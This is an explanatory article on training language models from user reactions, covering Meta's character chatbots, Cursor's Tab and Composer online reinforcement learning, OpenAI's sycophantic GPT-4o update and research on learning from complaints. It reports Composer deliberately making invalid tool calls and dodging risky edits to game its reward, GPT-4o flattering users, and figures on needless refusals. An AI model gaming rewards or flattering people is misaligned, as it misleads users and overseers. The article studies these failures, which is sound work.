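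The best-known improvement in the report is in instruction following. The score on IFEval, a test with requests that a program can check, rose from 59.2% in V2 to 84.8% in V7. V7 came before the public launch, so public feedback played no part. The standard Llama 3 model of the same size scored 87.5%. General knowledge scores also rose by eight points between V2 and V3. Feedback on chat style is unlikely to cause such a rise, so other changes in the model or its training data probably contributed. A more relevant measure is how often the chatbot broke the instructions for its character when testers mildly provoked it. This fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, as annotators flagged and rewrote such replies.

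Training in rounds let Meta fix faults that appeared only when people used the model. People who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English because the reward model favoured English. After Meta collected extra comparisons and added examples from the failed conversations, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Needless refusals on internal prompts rose from 20% in V1 to 29% in V5, then fell to 15% by V15. For public conversations, *CharacterFlywheel* gives different refusal rates in its text and its table, but both show a large fall. The text also describes a spike in emojis in V11 and V12, while the table shows a smaller share of replies with emojis in V12 than in V10.

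On safety, Nie and colleagues describe automatic filters, human review and adversarial testing before each release. They report how often the model refused requests it should have answered, but not how often it produced something unsafe, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether unsafe responses became more common as refusals fell.

### Engagement as a target

Nie and colleagues chose engagement because a social conversation has no correct answer to check against. For an entertainment product, engagement is a reasonable sign that people enjoy the conversations, though people can also return to something that is bad for them.

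Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes a Stanford experiment, published in *Science* in March 2026, on sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Among 2,405 participants, those who talked once with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right in a dispute and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, and returning would have counted as a success in an A/B test of engagement.

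Between V1 and V8 of Meta's characters, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63%, and replies became more cooperative and less preachy over the early versions. Nie and colleagues count these changes as better quality, and they may be right, but a model learning to flatter would change in the same ways. None of the measures they list separates warmth from flattery, so they can't show whether the characters became sycophantic. The Stanford researchers used a test that could separate the two. They took about 2,000 Reddit forum stories in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and found that AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A company could run the same stories through every new version.

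### A code editor that updates several times a day

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on users' reactions far more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

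$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the policy's expected reward only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible later suggestions.

The training method estimates how to improve the policy from the policy's own actions, so in principle the data is out of date after a single update. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before the next step. This release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor receives more than 400 million requests a day, so it can collect data quickly.

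The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit is fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. A separate filter trained on stored reactions might achieve much of the same benefit, and Jackson and colleagues say that GitHub's rival product used one. They do not compare their model with a filter or say that the result came from an A/B test.

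Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on its own. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of benchmarks and releases it. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but these simulate the computer much better than they simulate the user. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make overoptimisation more likely, but they report no test of this.

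In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the margins of error or the length of the test. An edit that stays in the code is a better sign of success than a polite reply, but it may still contain a bug that nobody has noticed.

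### Two ways to avoid a bad score

During this training, Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a real attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

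Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could not be penalized for code it had not written. A good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, so the problem was harder to see in any one conversation. Cursor noticed it by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward after seeing that rate fall steeply.

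In both cases the policy had learned to choose an action that earned zero reward. Tab's reward also includes such an action, but it is there so that the model makes no suggestion when it is unsure. When people ask an agent to do a job, doing nothing is usually a failure, and the reward has to score it as one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who want their code to work will complain. They call each attempted exploit a bug report. That is fair if someone reads the report, but users' reactions did not correct the policy by themselves here. In the case of the questions, engineers had to notice the falling edit rate and rewrite the reward. With a five-hour cycle, a policy can get worse several times a day before anyone looks.

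### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

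OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the technical details. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

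A small change in the reward weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 3 points higher. The honest reply scores 0.2 higher overall with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.2 lower with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the KL penalty is weak, the policy can then switch almost completely from honest replies to flattering ones.

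Thumbs clicks are fresh human labels on the product's latest responses, which a fixed dataset lacks. They did not stop the model from getting worse, because many of the people who clicked presumably liked the flattery. Stored clicks would probably have the same bias. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs reward, so it is not certain how much of the change that reward caused. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a response from Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, that including any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

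Testing before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. But the A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs clicks that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to win clicks would do well on them. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

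OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the A/B tests were positive. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in training, to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target for ChatGPT, but it takes longer to measure, so waiting for it slows each round.

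In a later case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the increase to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality, not to users' clicks. It became obvious only across several generations of models, because no evaluation score had dropped and one goblin in an answer could be charming. A developer could have found it sooner by giving each generation the same stored prompts and counting unusual words.

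### Learning from what users write next

Users also react in words, such as by repeating a request, pointing out a mistake or saying thank you, and companies store enormous numbers of these messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied them in two public collections: WildChat, where people used GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were testing chatbots.

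Users often gave feedback, particularly late in a conversation, and most of it was negative. Praise was rare and hard to trust. In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did. In the simulated shop described earlier, polite reactions to failures caused a similar problem.

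Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve training. For each reply that drew a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote a better one, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. For each condition, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models with SFT on 20,000 conversations. The table gives average scores, as judged by GPT-4, on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones.

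| Logs and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that using them teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which is harmful when the request is already clear. For example, a user might ask for a letter to the landlord about the boiler and then add, "Say that we have a baby." The improved letter mentions the baby, and the model learns to produce that letter from the original request, which didn't mention one.

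*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting feedback to avoid this. A correction that points out something any good answer would have needed changes the model's default behaviour. An optional preference goes to a separate component, which determines whether it suits the new request. Messages that contain neither, such as a change of subject, produce no positive update.

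Others blame the way researchers have measured the results. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise replies with and without access to real complaints, excluding complaints that reflected only one user's taste. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint had worked, a strong language model asked which revision was better chose the successful one just 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's. If such judges miss real corrections, benchmarks that depend on them will undervalue user feedback.

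That may explain part of the poor WildBench results. One weakness in the evidence is that a language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). On artificial errors, where the right answer was known, the kappa was 0.81, and feedback still helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only the revisions, not whether a model trained on them would improve.

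### Gains from stored conversations

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on real feedback, and without writing new replies. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had already seen the user's next message. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives token $i$ of the reply without that message, and $q_i$ the probability with it, the token's score is

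$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, and the model answers "Yes, water is wet". The user replies, "I said yes or no only." If the comma after "Yes" had a probability of 40% before the complaint and 10% after it, its score is $\log(0.1/0.4) \approx -1.4$, and training makes it less likely. The probability of "Yes" stays the same or rises. When the user's next message is unrelated to the model's reply, the scores are close to zero, so the model learns little from it.

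Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for its clear feedback. The model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2, from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. With 14,000 random conversations instead, the first two gains were about half as large, and the score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the selected conversations gained eight points on AlpacaEval 2 but got slightly worse on the hard prompts. These small losses resemble the WildBench results of Liu and colleagues, and suggest that ordinary feedback is more useful for style and simple instructions than for difficult work.

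The complaints were essential. When Kleine Buening and colleagues ran plain supervised fine-tuning on the chatbot replies in the same conversations, the smaller model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those replies came from older models, and more than half the conversations contained some sign of dissatisfaction.

All of this training used a fixed dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies in it, so the Qwen models learned from users' reactions to other models' mistakes. In a separate experiment, the model learned online from simulated users. After 50 interactions, its replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time according to one user's preferences. When that user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use the same adaptability to lead a model step by step into unsafe behaviour.

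A company with its own logs could easily test how much fresh feedback matters for its product. It would train one copy of its current model on complaints about that model's replies and another on the same number of complaints about an older version's replies, then serve the two copies to users at random.
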